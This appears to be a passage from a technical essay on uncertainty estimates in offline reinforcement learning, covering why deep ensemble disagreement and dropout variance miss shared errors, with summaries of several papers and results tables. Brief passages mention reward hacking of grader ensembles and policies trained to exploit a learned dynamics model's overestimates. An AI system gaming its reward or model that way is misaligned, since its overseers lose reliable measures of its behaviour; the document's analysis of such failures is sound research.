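Deep ensembles are well regarded because they did well in comparisons with other methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that five-member ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian method on ten regression datasets when scored by log-likelihood, which rewards accurate predictions with suitable uncertainty. The ensembles' average errors were sometimes slightly larger. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using five networks instead of one cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and using ten cut it to 18.7%.

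They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of its predictions on letters rose much faster than it did with dropout, which confidently labeled some letters as digits. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. This shared mistake was harmless, but it happened on the kind of input the ensemble was meant to flag.

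In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison of ten-member ensembles and several rival methods on image, text, advertising and genomic data. They applied 80 distortions to two of the image datasets, using 16 types at five intensities. Ensembles did best on most measures, and their lead generally widened as the distortions grew stronger. Most of the gain came from the first five members. However, a Bayesian network did best on handwritten digits, and dropout overtook ensembles on one score for the advertising data once more than 60% of the categorical features were randomly replaced.

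Ovadia and colleagues also found that every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the data moved away from the training set. The best method they tested could therefore still be badly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

Another limitation is that nearly all these scores evaluate the ensemble's combined prediction. Averaging several networks improves accuracy and makes extreme probabilities more moderate, which raises the scores even if the networks' disagreement at a particular input poorly predicts the error there. An agent with an uncertainty penalty uses that disagreement directly, and these benchmarks provide much weaker evidence about how well disagreement predicts error.

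### A frequentist account

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a theoretical reason to trust ensemble disagreement. They want to estimate Bayesian mutual information, which is how much less uncertain a prediction would become if one knew the right weights. This is usually impossible to compute, so they approximate it with the frequentist bootstrap, which retrains the network on many randomly reweighted copies of the dataset and records how much the predictions vary. They prove that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian quantity tends to 1 as the dataset grows.

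Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate in two. One part comes from reweighting the data, and the other from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. They tested four classification tasks, two with photographs, one with skin lesions, and one with news articles. The reweighting part was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times the size of the seed part. The ensemble's disagreement was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part, and the rank correlation between the disagreement and the seed part was 0.87 to 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an estimate that is correct in the limit.

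Their proof does not closely match their experiments, though. For the proof, they assume that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities and that enough data would single it out, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for deep networks. Under that assumption, any error that all members share vanishes as data accumulate, so the proof excludes the failure that matters most here. The proof also concerns the best-fitting network for each reweighted dataset. If there is only one such network and training finds it, the seed contributes nothing. In the experiments, however, the seed contributed most of the estimate, so the theorem does not cover the variation that an ensemble measures.

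Jain and Bates also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This is good advice for reducing the random variation between networks. But epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the kind that more data would reduce, and a larger ensemble adds no information about the world.

### Shared and individual error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a little algebra to show exactly what disagreement between ensemble members can measure. The paper studies groups of language models that grade text, but the result holds for any ensemble that predicts a number.

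Let an ensemble have J members, and let e_j be the error of member j at some input, meaning its prediction minus the true value. Write the error as

e_j = c + u_j

where c is the shared error, the same for all members, and u_j is the individual error of member j. Assume that c and all the u_j are independent and average to zero over inputs, and that the u_j all have the same variance.

The error of the ensemble's mean prediction is c plus the average of the u_j. Averaging shrinks the individual part and leaves the shared part alone:

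variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' predictions and their mean. When one subtracts the mean from a member's prediction, the true value cancels, and so does c:

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J)·Var(u)

The same results can be written in terms of σ², the error variance of a single member, and ρ, the correlation between the errors of two members. Here σ² = Var(c) + Var(u) and ρ = Var(c)/σ², so

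variance of the mean's error = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J

With five members and an error correlation of 0.8, the first formula gives the mean an expected squared error of σ²·(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.84σ², so averaging five networks is hardly better than using one. The second formula gives an expected disagreement of σ²·0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16σ². The two always add up to σ², so if σ² is fixed, any error that does not appear as disagreement remains in the mean.

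| Error correlation (five members) | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Typical error ÷ typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ² | 0.16σ² | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.96σ² | 0.04σ² | 4.9 |

The last column is the square root of the second column divided by the square root of the third. It is roughly the penalty weight λ that would make the penalty as large as a typical error. If the correlation is 0.5 on familiar inputs and 0.95 on unfamiliar ones, a λ of 1.2 is correct for the familiar inputs but about four times too small for the unfamiliar ones.

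Adding members does not help much when their errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, going from five members to a hundred lowers the error variance of the mean only from 0.84σ² to 0.802σ², and adding more can't bring it below 0.8σ². Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). At the same correlation, five members are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and the effective number approaches 1.25 as more are added.

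The other common estimates also miss errors that the members share. MOReL's discrepancy is a difference between predictions, so c cancels there too. Taking the minimum over several Q-functions lowers the estimate to allow for their individual errors, but if they all share an overestimate of 10, that error stays in the minimum.

Ensemble members share errors because they share training data, an architecture and a training objective. If a sensor in the records reads two degrees too high, every member learns the wrong temperature. In the earlier example of two ReLU networks trained on x², almost all the error far from the data was shared. At a distance of 10, their mean was off by 100, but each network was only 2 away from that mean. Some ensembles also share their early layers to save computation. When an agent searches many actions for the highest score, it tends to select ones with a large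 positive c.

### What the members' outputs cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside information or further assumptions, no formula based on the members' predictions can detect the error they share. This holds for the variance and for any formula that another network learns from those predictions.

Let q be the true value at each input, and let h be any function of the input that averages to zero. Suppose the true value were q + h instead, while the members' predictions stayed the same. Every member's error would change by −h, so the shared error would change from c to c − h and the individual errors would not change. The predictions are identical in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the predictions can detect the difference in shared error.

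In the earlier three-action example, the ensemble members agree on the same mistake about action C. Every statistic of their predictions for C would be the same whether its true reward were 3 or −10.

Outside information could be a measurement of the true value, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. If the measurement has random noise with variance τ², the noise shifts the apparent error of every member by the same amount, so it cannot be distinguished from shared error. It adds τ² to the apparent error variance of the mean and leaves the disagreement unchanged. They show that two measurements with independent noise solve the problem, because the covariance between the members' errors against one measurement and their errors against the other has no noise term. For an offline agent facing an unfamiliar action, the obvious way to get a measurement is to take the action, which the agent is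 supposed to avoid.

The limit applies to uncertainty estimates computed only from the members' outputs. A method that also uses an input's distance from the training data is not subject to it, but relies on an assumption about how errors grow with that distance.

### Ensemble variance as the effect of more capacity

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) shows what ensemble disagreement measures, if not the ensemble's error, for a simplified kind of network called a random-feature model. This model has one layer of hidden units whose incoming weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the weights on the units' outputs. The models are overparameterized, meaning they have more hidden units, D, than training examples, N. They can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training picks the solution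 with the smallest weights. Ensemble members differ only in their random hidden units.

The main theorem is that the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals, at every input, the prediction of a single model with infinitely many hidden units. The variance of the members' predictions is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much a member's prediction would change, on average, if that member had unlimited capacity.

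This matches the split into shared and individual error, where the shared error c is the infinitely wide model's error and the individual error u_j is the difference between member j's prediction and that model's. An infinitely wide model trained on the same records can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar action, and the variance does not depend on that error.

In one special case the variance does have a Bayesian reading. If the hidden units' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, then the variance at a test input is

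r²·‖h‖²/(D − N − 1)

Here r² is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would assign to the input, and ‖h‖ measures the size of the infinitely wide model's function, which is the same for all inputs. The variance therefore ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process would, but its scale depends on the number of hidden units. With 1,000 training examples, going from 2,001 hidden units to 101,001 divides the variance by 100, even though the data and the infinitely wide model's error stay the same.

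Ordinary hidden units don't satisfy the Gaussian condition. If the inputs have fewer dimensions than there are training examples, the signals reaching a ReLU unit on those examples can determine its incoming weights, and hence its output on any test input. The variance then depends on the test input in a more complicated way than the simple formula predicts. In an experiment with six training examples and 200 ReLU units, the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's uncertainty differed substantially across the input range. Dern and colleagues conclude that, except under special assumptions, ensemble variance doesn't correspond to any standard Bayesian or frequentist notion of uncertainty.

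The theorem does not cover deep networks, whose hidden layers also learn, so the evidence that it carries over to them is experimental. Dern and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices and found that ensembles performed about as well as single larger networks with the same total number of weights. The match between ensembles and one very large network was less close than for random-feature models. They also describe 2022 experiments by Abe and colleagues on many architectures and datasets. The predictions of an ensemble, for example of four image classifiers, correlated strongly with those of a single network four times as wide, input by input, on both familiar and out-of-distribution data.

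I think the capacity reading is a reasonable working description of deep ensembles, but it does not make their variance useless. Predictions may well depend more on capacity where data are scarce, and the variance would then still rank some unfamiliar inputs correctly. But we lack a reason to expect this everywhere. Jain and Bates agree with Dern and colleagues that an ensemble's disagreement comes from the randomness of training. They disagree about whether the amount of that randomness tracks the lack of data, and one way to test this is to change the size of the network while keeping the data fixed.

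### Disagreement in larger networks

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) ran this test in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. They reasoned that epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data increase, rise with the number of weights (since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways), and be higher for out-of-distribution inputs. They then trained ten-member ensembles of networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), varying the width of the layers and the number of training examples. They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information.

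On the digits, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On the photographs, uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few examples, where the researchers expected it to peak. This low region is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because larger networks were generally more accurate for a fixed training set. An ensemble of ten convolutional networks behaved similarly. Below about a thousand training photographs, adding data raised the ensemble's uncertainty, and its estimates barely separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones.

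The effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs depended on the dataset. For networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing always received higher average uncertainty than digits, though in the ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew. For networks trained on object photographs, pictures of house numbers received lower average uncertainty than familiar photographs when large networks had few training examples and when small networks had many. In both cases the detection score fell below 0.5, the score of random guessing. Large networks with plenty of data detected the house numbers well.

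At least as a measure of familiarity, a penalty that scores below 0.5 is worse for a pessimistic agent than no penalty, because it would on average be smaller for unfamiliar inputs and so push the agent toward them. These were image classifiers, and dynamics models and value functions may behave differently, but an offline agent could easily also have a large network trained on few records.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation that begins with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member is the average of M networks, its individual error has only 1/M of the variance, so the members disagree less as M grows, while their shared error stays the same. Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on the object photographs and grouped them in different ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed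 less on pictures of house numbers, and detection of those pictures gradually got worse. Kirsch notes that the drop in detection, though modest, is as large as the difference between leading methods and simple baselines.

A further hypothesis is that a wide network already contains an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch repeated the digit experiment with ten-member ensembles of increasingly wide networks. As width increased, mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of the clothing pictures still improved slightly.

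"Collapse" may be too strong a word here, because the estimates shrank but still ranked the inputs well. But an agent with a fixed λ would have a much weaker penalty after switching to wider networks, and these results don't show that a larger λ would fully compensate.

To look for evidence of hidden ensembles, Kirsch searched a single wide network for ten subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well. The ten subnetworks disagreed with one another nearly as much as the members of a real ensemble of equally wide networks. I think this is weak support, because the search rewarded subsets for differing. Kirsch claims only that the result is consistent with the hypothesis.

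### Graph networks

The architecture can also make members agree. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained standard five-member ensembles on eight datasets and repeated the experiments ten times. Graph neural networks work on data such as road maps and molecules, and in each layer, every node combines its own information with that of its neighbors.

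The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds at unmeasured points on a road network. The trivial baseline in the table fits one Gaussian to the training speeds and uses it as the forecast for every point. The negative log-likelihood scores the whole forecast, including its stated uncertainty, and lower is better.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
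| Trivial baseline | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the baseline, but its forecasts were so overconfident that the probability density they assigned to the true speeds was, on average, only about 0.36 times the baseline's. The ensemble's uncertainty was low across the map and sometimes spiked at points where the speed was known, whereas the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose with distance from the measured points.

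On the other datasets, ensembles usually beat a single network by small margins. They gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability in classification and typically about 5% more in regression, with a best case of 14%. The corresponding gain in computer vision is about 20%. To find where the regression gains came from, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's mean prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. The score barely changed on two of the three regression datasets tested, so the gain on those two came almost entirely from a more accurate mean rather than from disagreement among members.

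Disagreement was close to zero. In regression, it was well below the members' estimate of the noise, whereas an earlier study of computer vision reported disagreement about five times as large as the noise. Vieira and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs by training on nodes with sparsely connected neighborhoods and testing on nodes with densely connected ones. The share of variance that the ensemble's predictions explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36 on one dataset, but the ensemble's advantage over a single network stayed below 3%. The members still agreed even though their errors had grown. The experiment measured how good the predictions were on unfamiliar nodes, but not how well disagreement would detect those nodes.

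The five ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Averaging their weights generally produced a worse network, which would be surprising if they were near-copies of each other.

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothing. Because each node mixes its information with its neighbors', predictions tend to change little from one node to the next. They define a set of predictions' energy as the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of the squared difference between the two predictions. If all members fit the labeled nodes exactly, then

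total disagreement ≤ (B − E_min)/g

where B is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy that any predictions matching the labels can have, and g is small when some unlabeled nodes are poorly connected to labeled ones. The theorem covers tasks that predict something about each node, and it does not guarantee that training keeps B small.

In a row of three nodes with both ends labeled 0, a prediction of x for the middle node has energy 2x², so E_min is 0 and g is 2. If smooth members have an average energy of at most 0.02, their total disagreement is at most 0.01, so their predictions for the middle node have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. The true value there could still be 5.

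## Why dropout variance does not track missing data

Training an ensemble requires training every one of its networks. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network, and some offline agents use it instead of an ensemble.

### One network, many predictions

Dropout began as a guard against overfitting. At each training step, a random draw switches off each unit with some probability p, and the network has to predict with the units that remain. Normally all units stay on once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching at prediction time:

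1. Run the same input through the network T times, with a new random draw each time.
2. Use the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
3. Use the variance of the T outputs as the epistemic uncertainty, and add an estimate of the noise if the total uncertainty is needed.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave this procedure a theoretical justification in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. A Bayesian treatment of a network uses the data to compute a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights that shows which settings remain plausible. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers pick a simpler family of distributions and search for the member closest to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani used the family produced by randomly setting columns of the weight matrices to zero, as dropout does. They showed that ordinary dropout training with weight decay carries out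 this search for a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several Gaussian processes. They claim that a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of that model. The approximation can still be poor, because even the closest member of the family may be far from the posterior.

In their experiments, dropout matched or beat two other approximate Bayesian methods on almost every measure across ten regression datasets. The test examples were random splits of the same data, so the comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. They also extrapolated measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond the training period. The spread of the dropout predictions grew with distance from that period for a ReLU network and stayed bounded for a tanh network, and both networks predicted the wrong values.

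### What the variance is made of

Suppose dropout acts only on the units feeding the last layer, which computes f = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b. Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Dropout multiplies each term by zᵢ/(1 − p), where zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output unchanged. Since zᵢ has variance p(1 − p), the multiplier has variance p/(1 − p). The draws are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

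variance of f = p/(1 − p) · Σ (wᵢaᵢ)²

The formula contains the weights, the activations and a dropout probability that the designer chose, but no term for how many training examples lie near the input. If dropout also acts on earlier layers, the activations vary too and the formula is no longer exact, but the exact variance still has no such term.

The formula measures how heavily a prediction relies on a few units. When p is 0.1 and 100 units each contribute 0.1 to a prediction of 10, the standard deviation is 0.33. If 25 units each contribute 0.4 instead, the prediction is still 10 but the standard deviation is 0.67.

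When d units contribute equally to a prediction, its standard deviation under dropout is the size of the prediction times √(p/((1 − p)d)). With 100 units and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is a thirtieth of the prediction. An uncertainty penalty with λ = 10 then removes a third of every positive prediction and leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Real networks are less uniform, but the example shows that the standard deviation can depend on the size of a prediction but not on its error.

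Training data affect the variance indirectly. The expected squared error under dropout equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance, so training lowers the variance at the training inputs, but nothing in training raises it elsewhere. An unfamiliar input that produces activations similar to those of the training inputs therefore gets a similar variance.

### More data, same spread

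Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) raised a related objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training minimizes an average over the dataset, which does not change if every example is copied a thousand times. With a fixed dropout rate p and fixed weight decay, the network therefore learns the same weights, and its predictions have the same spread. A Bayesian posterior would narrow because the additional observations provide more evidence.

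When a linear network with dropout estimates the mean of a random quantity, the ratio of the spread to the prediction depends only on the dropout probability p and the number of units. The spread therefore can't shrink to zero unless the prediction does too. This affects an agent that chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other. If the agent picks whichever machine looks better under a random dropout draw, it keeps choosing the worse one at some minimum rate however long it plays.

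The objection holds weight decay fixed, but in Osband's linear case, shrinking it as the dataset grows doesn't help, since the ratio of spread to prediction does not depend on weight decay. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the Bayesian interpretation requires this shrinking.

*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) gives a better reply. It accepts the point about a fixed p, argues that p should fall toward zero as data accumulate, and learns a separate p for each layer during training. The training objective includes a term that pushes p toward 0.5, but this term is divided by the number of examples, so it loses influence as the dataset grows. On data from a noisy straight line, the learned probabilities were near 0.5 with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty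 fell as well. The same happened in a learned dynamics model for a pendulum on a cart as the agent collected more experience.

Learning p addresses the objection about the amount of data, but not the one about where the data lie, because the same p applies to every input. If an operator adds a million records of familiar actions, p falls and the spread tends to shrink for unfamiliar actions too, although nothing new is known about them. This may partly explain why concrete dropout did so badly outside the training range in the earlier pendulum test.

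### A gap in the middle of the data

In a network with one hidden layer, the formula can give a lower variance in a gap between data points than at the data. For example, a network with two ReLU units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), both with an output weight of 1, computes the absolute value of x. At p = 0.5 the factor p/(1 − p) is 1, so the variance is x². If all the training data lie near x = −1 and x = 1, the standard deviation is about 1 at the data and zero in the middle of the gap. A penalty based on the standard deviation would therefore be lowest there, where the agent has no data.

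Foong and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The variance is a sum of squared ReLU activations with positive weights, and each squared activation is a convex function of the input, so the variance is convex too. Between any two inputs, it therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. If the variance is low at two clusters of data, it must also be low everywhere directly between them. Better training can't fix this, because it holds for every setting of the weights.

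The theorem does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, these networks can approximate any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely. But training did not produce such weights. Between two clusters of points, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times smaller than that of exact Bayesian inference in a very wide version of the same network, and adding layers did not help. When training started from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, it removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

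They also checked whether the variance could show where data were missing in a real dataset of 11,934 ship-engine measurements. They started each model with five examples, then added the example with the highest variance, 50 times. The table gives the error after these additions, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

| Model | Examples chosen by variance | Examples chosen at random |
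|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (one-layer network) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, three hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |

With one hidden layer, using dropout's variance to choose was much worse than choosing at random. Dropout with three layers was the only approximate method that benefited from using its own variance, improving by about 10%, compared with a factor of three for the Gaussian process.

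Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a more direct test. They estimated a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, leaving a gap in the middle from −0.5 to 0.5. They compared a dropout network (two hidden layers of 32 units, p = 0.15) with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior.

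The 95% intervals of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, whereas the dropout interval kept roughly the same width everywhere. Increasing the measurement noise widened the dropout interval, but by about the same amount in the gap as at the data. In a two-dimensional version, the true function oscillated rapidly inside a circle that contained no training points. The Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the circle, but dropout's variance was the same inside and outside, even though its errors inside were large.

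The variance was flat with each of four random seeds. Combining the predictions of networks trained with different seeds did make the uncertainty rise in the gap and beyond the data, much as in the Bayesian models. This improvement came from the spread between networks, which differed most where data were scarce, as in a deep ensemble. But having to train several networks removes dropout's computational advantage.

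These results come from small networks and toy functions, and Djupskås and colleagues call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. Their Gaussian process also isn't the one that a dropout network would approximate, so some mismatch was expected. The comparison by Foong and colleagues doesn't have that problem and shows the same weakness in the gap. Results beyond the ends of the data are less consistent, since Gal and Ghahramani saw the spread of a much larger ReLU network grow there. Both results fit the formula, because the spread depends on how fast the activations grow.

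Dropout is still widely used. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls it a common baseline and a lightweight option when computing power is limited, but warns that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes dropout among the detectors of unfamiliar actions that it compares with its own.

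### Detecting altered environments

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested dropout in an agent's value function. The agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid, past a wall, to a goal in the right half. The researchers then swapped the two sides to create states the agent had never seen, and compared the uncertainty of its chosen actions in the two versions over 10,000 training episodes.

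Neither ordinary nor concrete dropout gave consistently higher uncertainty in the swapped version. It was sometimes higher early in training, but the order later reversed. Their uncertainty in the familiar version did not reliably fall with experience, and sometimes rose. A bootstrapped network was more uncertain in the swapped version throughout training, so a simple threshold could have flagged the unfamiliar states. Its ten output heads share their hidden layers, and each trains on a random fifth of the experience. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested only one small environment and left open whether dropout's failure was general.

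Later evidence is mixed. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two standard balancing tasks, for example by strengthening gravity or lengthening a pole. They scored each method on how well its uncertainty separated the altered versions from the originals, where 0.5 is chance. On the pole-and-cart task, the best average over five trials was 0.71 for dropout and 0.88 for an ensemble. On the pendulum task, it was 0.68 for dropout and 0.60 for the ensemble. These scores are not directly comparable because the methods did best on different alterations, but none is high enough for a safety check that has to catch nearly every unfamiliar state.

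### An agent that did well with dropout

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used dropout in an offline agent and got good results. Their method, UWAC, does not subtract a penalty. A Q-function learns by moving toward a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. UWAC estimates the variance of that target from 100 dropout passes and weights the squared error by

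β / variance

where β is a constant. An uncertain target thus has less influence on the Q-function, and a similar weight applies when the policy trains. The weight depends on the next action, which the policy proposes. As *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) points out, it does not measure how reliable the recorded step itself is.

UWAC beat BEAR, the algorithm it builds on, on most benchmark tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, it scored 127.4 to BEAR's 53.4 on a walking task whose data came half from an expert and half from a weaker agent. On simulated robot-hand tasks with a few human demonstrations each, it scored 65.0 to BEAR's −1.0 at twirling a pen and 10.7 to −0.3 at opening a door. It did worse than MOPO on three walking tasks with varied data from a half-trained agent.

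Wu and colleagues also offer evidence that dropout detects unfamiliar inputs. They deleted the records from one side of a simulated moon landing, and the uncertainty was higher on that side. But the deleted region lay at the edge of the data, where the spread of a ReLU network's predictions can grow simply because its activations do. In a walking task, they compared the variance of recorded actions with that of random actions in the same states. The random action had the lower variance about 15% of the time, which corresponds to their separation score of 0.845. Some overlap is expected, since many random actions in this task resemble recorded ones.

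The method can work with a weak estimate partly because BEAR already keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so dropout isn't the only protection against unfamiliar ones. Adding dropout to BEAR without the weighting did not help, so the method's gain did not come from dropout's usual effect on overfitting. Replacing dropout with an ensemble gave very similar performance on the robot hand, which suggests that performance there did not depend much on the quality of the estimate.

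Weighting targets by dropout variance may also help by limiting the influence of inflated value targets, whether or not the variance reflects missing data. Wu and colleagues observed that BEAR's performance collapsed soon after its value targets rose far above the returns it actually earned. Dropout variance tends to grow with the square of the prediction, so it is large for these inflated targets. Suppose the variance is exactly proportional to the square, the current estimate is near 0, and two targets are 10 and 1,000. The inflated target's error is 100 times larger, but its weight is 10,000 times smaller, so it has 100 times less effect on the update. This would interrupt the runaway growth. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation separately.

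The same mechanism offers little protection against an overestimate of ordinary size. UWAC caps 1/variance at 1.5, so every target with a variance below about 0.67 gets the full weight. If a disastrous action has a plausible predicted value that depends evenly on many units, its variance can fall below 0.67, and the Q-function then learns from the overestimate as if it were well supported.

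## Uncertainty in learned dynamics models

MOPO and MOReL take their penalties from a learned dynamics model. The agent uses the model to predict the next state, then predicts again from that predicted state. Each error becomes part of the next input, so the uncertainty estimate has to work on inputs that the model itself produced. Few of the tests described so far use a model this way.

### From one prediction to an imagined rollout

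Each ensemble member predicts the mean and variance of the next state and reward with separate sets of output layers. Training normally uses the likelihood objective of deep ensembles. MOPO trains seven such networks, generates predictions with the five that do best on validation data, and computes the penalty from all seven. MOReL uses four networks for both predictions and the penalty.

An imagined rollout, the simulated experience on which the policy trains, goes as follows:

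1. Start from a state in the recorded data.
2. Let the policy pick an action.
3. Predict the next state and reward, usually by drawing a sample from one member's Gaussian.
4. Compute the penalty from all members' outputs and subtract it from the reward.
5. Treat the predicted state as the current state and return to step 2, until the rollout reaches its set length.

MOPO's rollouts were one or five steps long, because errors tend to build up as a rollout gets longer.

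In step 3, a rollout can follow a single member, give every member the ensemble's average prediction, or let each member continue from its own predictions. This choice determines what the members' disagreement measures after fifty steps.

### Six penalties against the true error

Lu and colleagues tested how well six penalties track a model's real errors. Four were the MOPO penalty, the MOReL penalty, the ensemble standard deviation, and its square, the ensemble variance. The fifth, the log-likelihood variance, draws a next state from one ensemble member, computes that state's log-probability under every member, and takes the variance of the results. The sixth, the leave-one-out divergence, measures how far one random member's Gaussian lies from the combined Gaussian of the others.

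The tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers first trained each model on records from one policy and measured its errors on records from other policies. They then created harder cases by training policies inside the model with no penalty and keeping the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They loaded every state and action from these policies' rollouts into the physics simulator, which computed the true next state. Comparing this state with the model's prediction gave the model's one-step error on the states and actions that a policy reaches when it exploits the model. The simulator has no randomness, so if the value function changes smoothly with the state, a constant times this error is an upper bound on what MOPO's penalty has to cover.

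The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other records | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
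| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation was the best penalty or tied for best in every column, but on HalfCheetah its correlation with error fell from 0.82 on other records to 0.61 on the exploiting policies. If penalty and error followed a joint Gaussian distribution, the penalty would rank about 19% of pairs in the wrong order at a correlation of 0.82 and about 28% at 0.61. The correlation did not fall on Hopper. The exploiting policies had trained without a penalty, so training had not pushed them toward errors that the penalty misses.

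The median error over thousands of rollouts rose with the number of steps, but a single rollout could produce one very wrong prediction and then return to accurate ones. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well each penalty detected the largest errors. The ensemble standard deviation scored 0.93 at separating the worst 1% of steps from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. Its average precision, the share of flagged steps that were among the worst 1%, averaged over flagging thresholds, was only 0.25. An agent that avoided flagged steps would mostly avoid steps that the model had predicted acceptably.

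The same penalties were worse at flagging states and actions far from the training data than at flagging large errors. The separation score was 0.79 for the most distant 10%, compared with 0.90 for the 10% of steps with the largest errors. In one Hopper rollout, the model made a bad prediction for a state and action that closely resembled the data, and later made accurate predictions for some states and actions that did not.

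This can be an advantage, because a penalty that rises and falls with the model's errors lets the agent use new actions whose results the model predicts well. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be why model-based methods succeed.

This is a danger because the evidence that distant predictions were accurate came from the simulator, which an offline agent does not have. The laws of motion in these simulators are the same everywhere, so a network that has learned how joints move in one gait has a fair chance of predicting another. In other settings, an unfamiliar region may follow different rules, as the icy road did in the earlier braking example, and ensemble members that all carry over the familiar rule will still agree. In both cases the agent sees low disagreement far from the data, so it can't tell whether the predictions are accurate. Lu and colleagues relate the weak detection of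 distant inputs to feature collapse.

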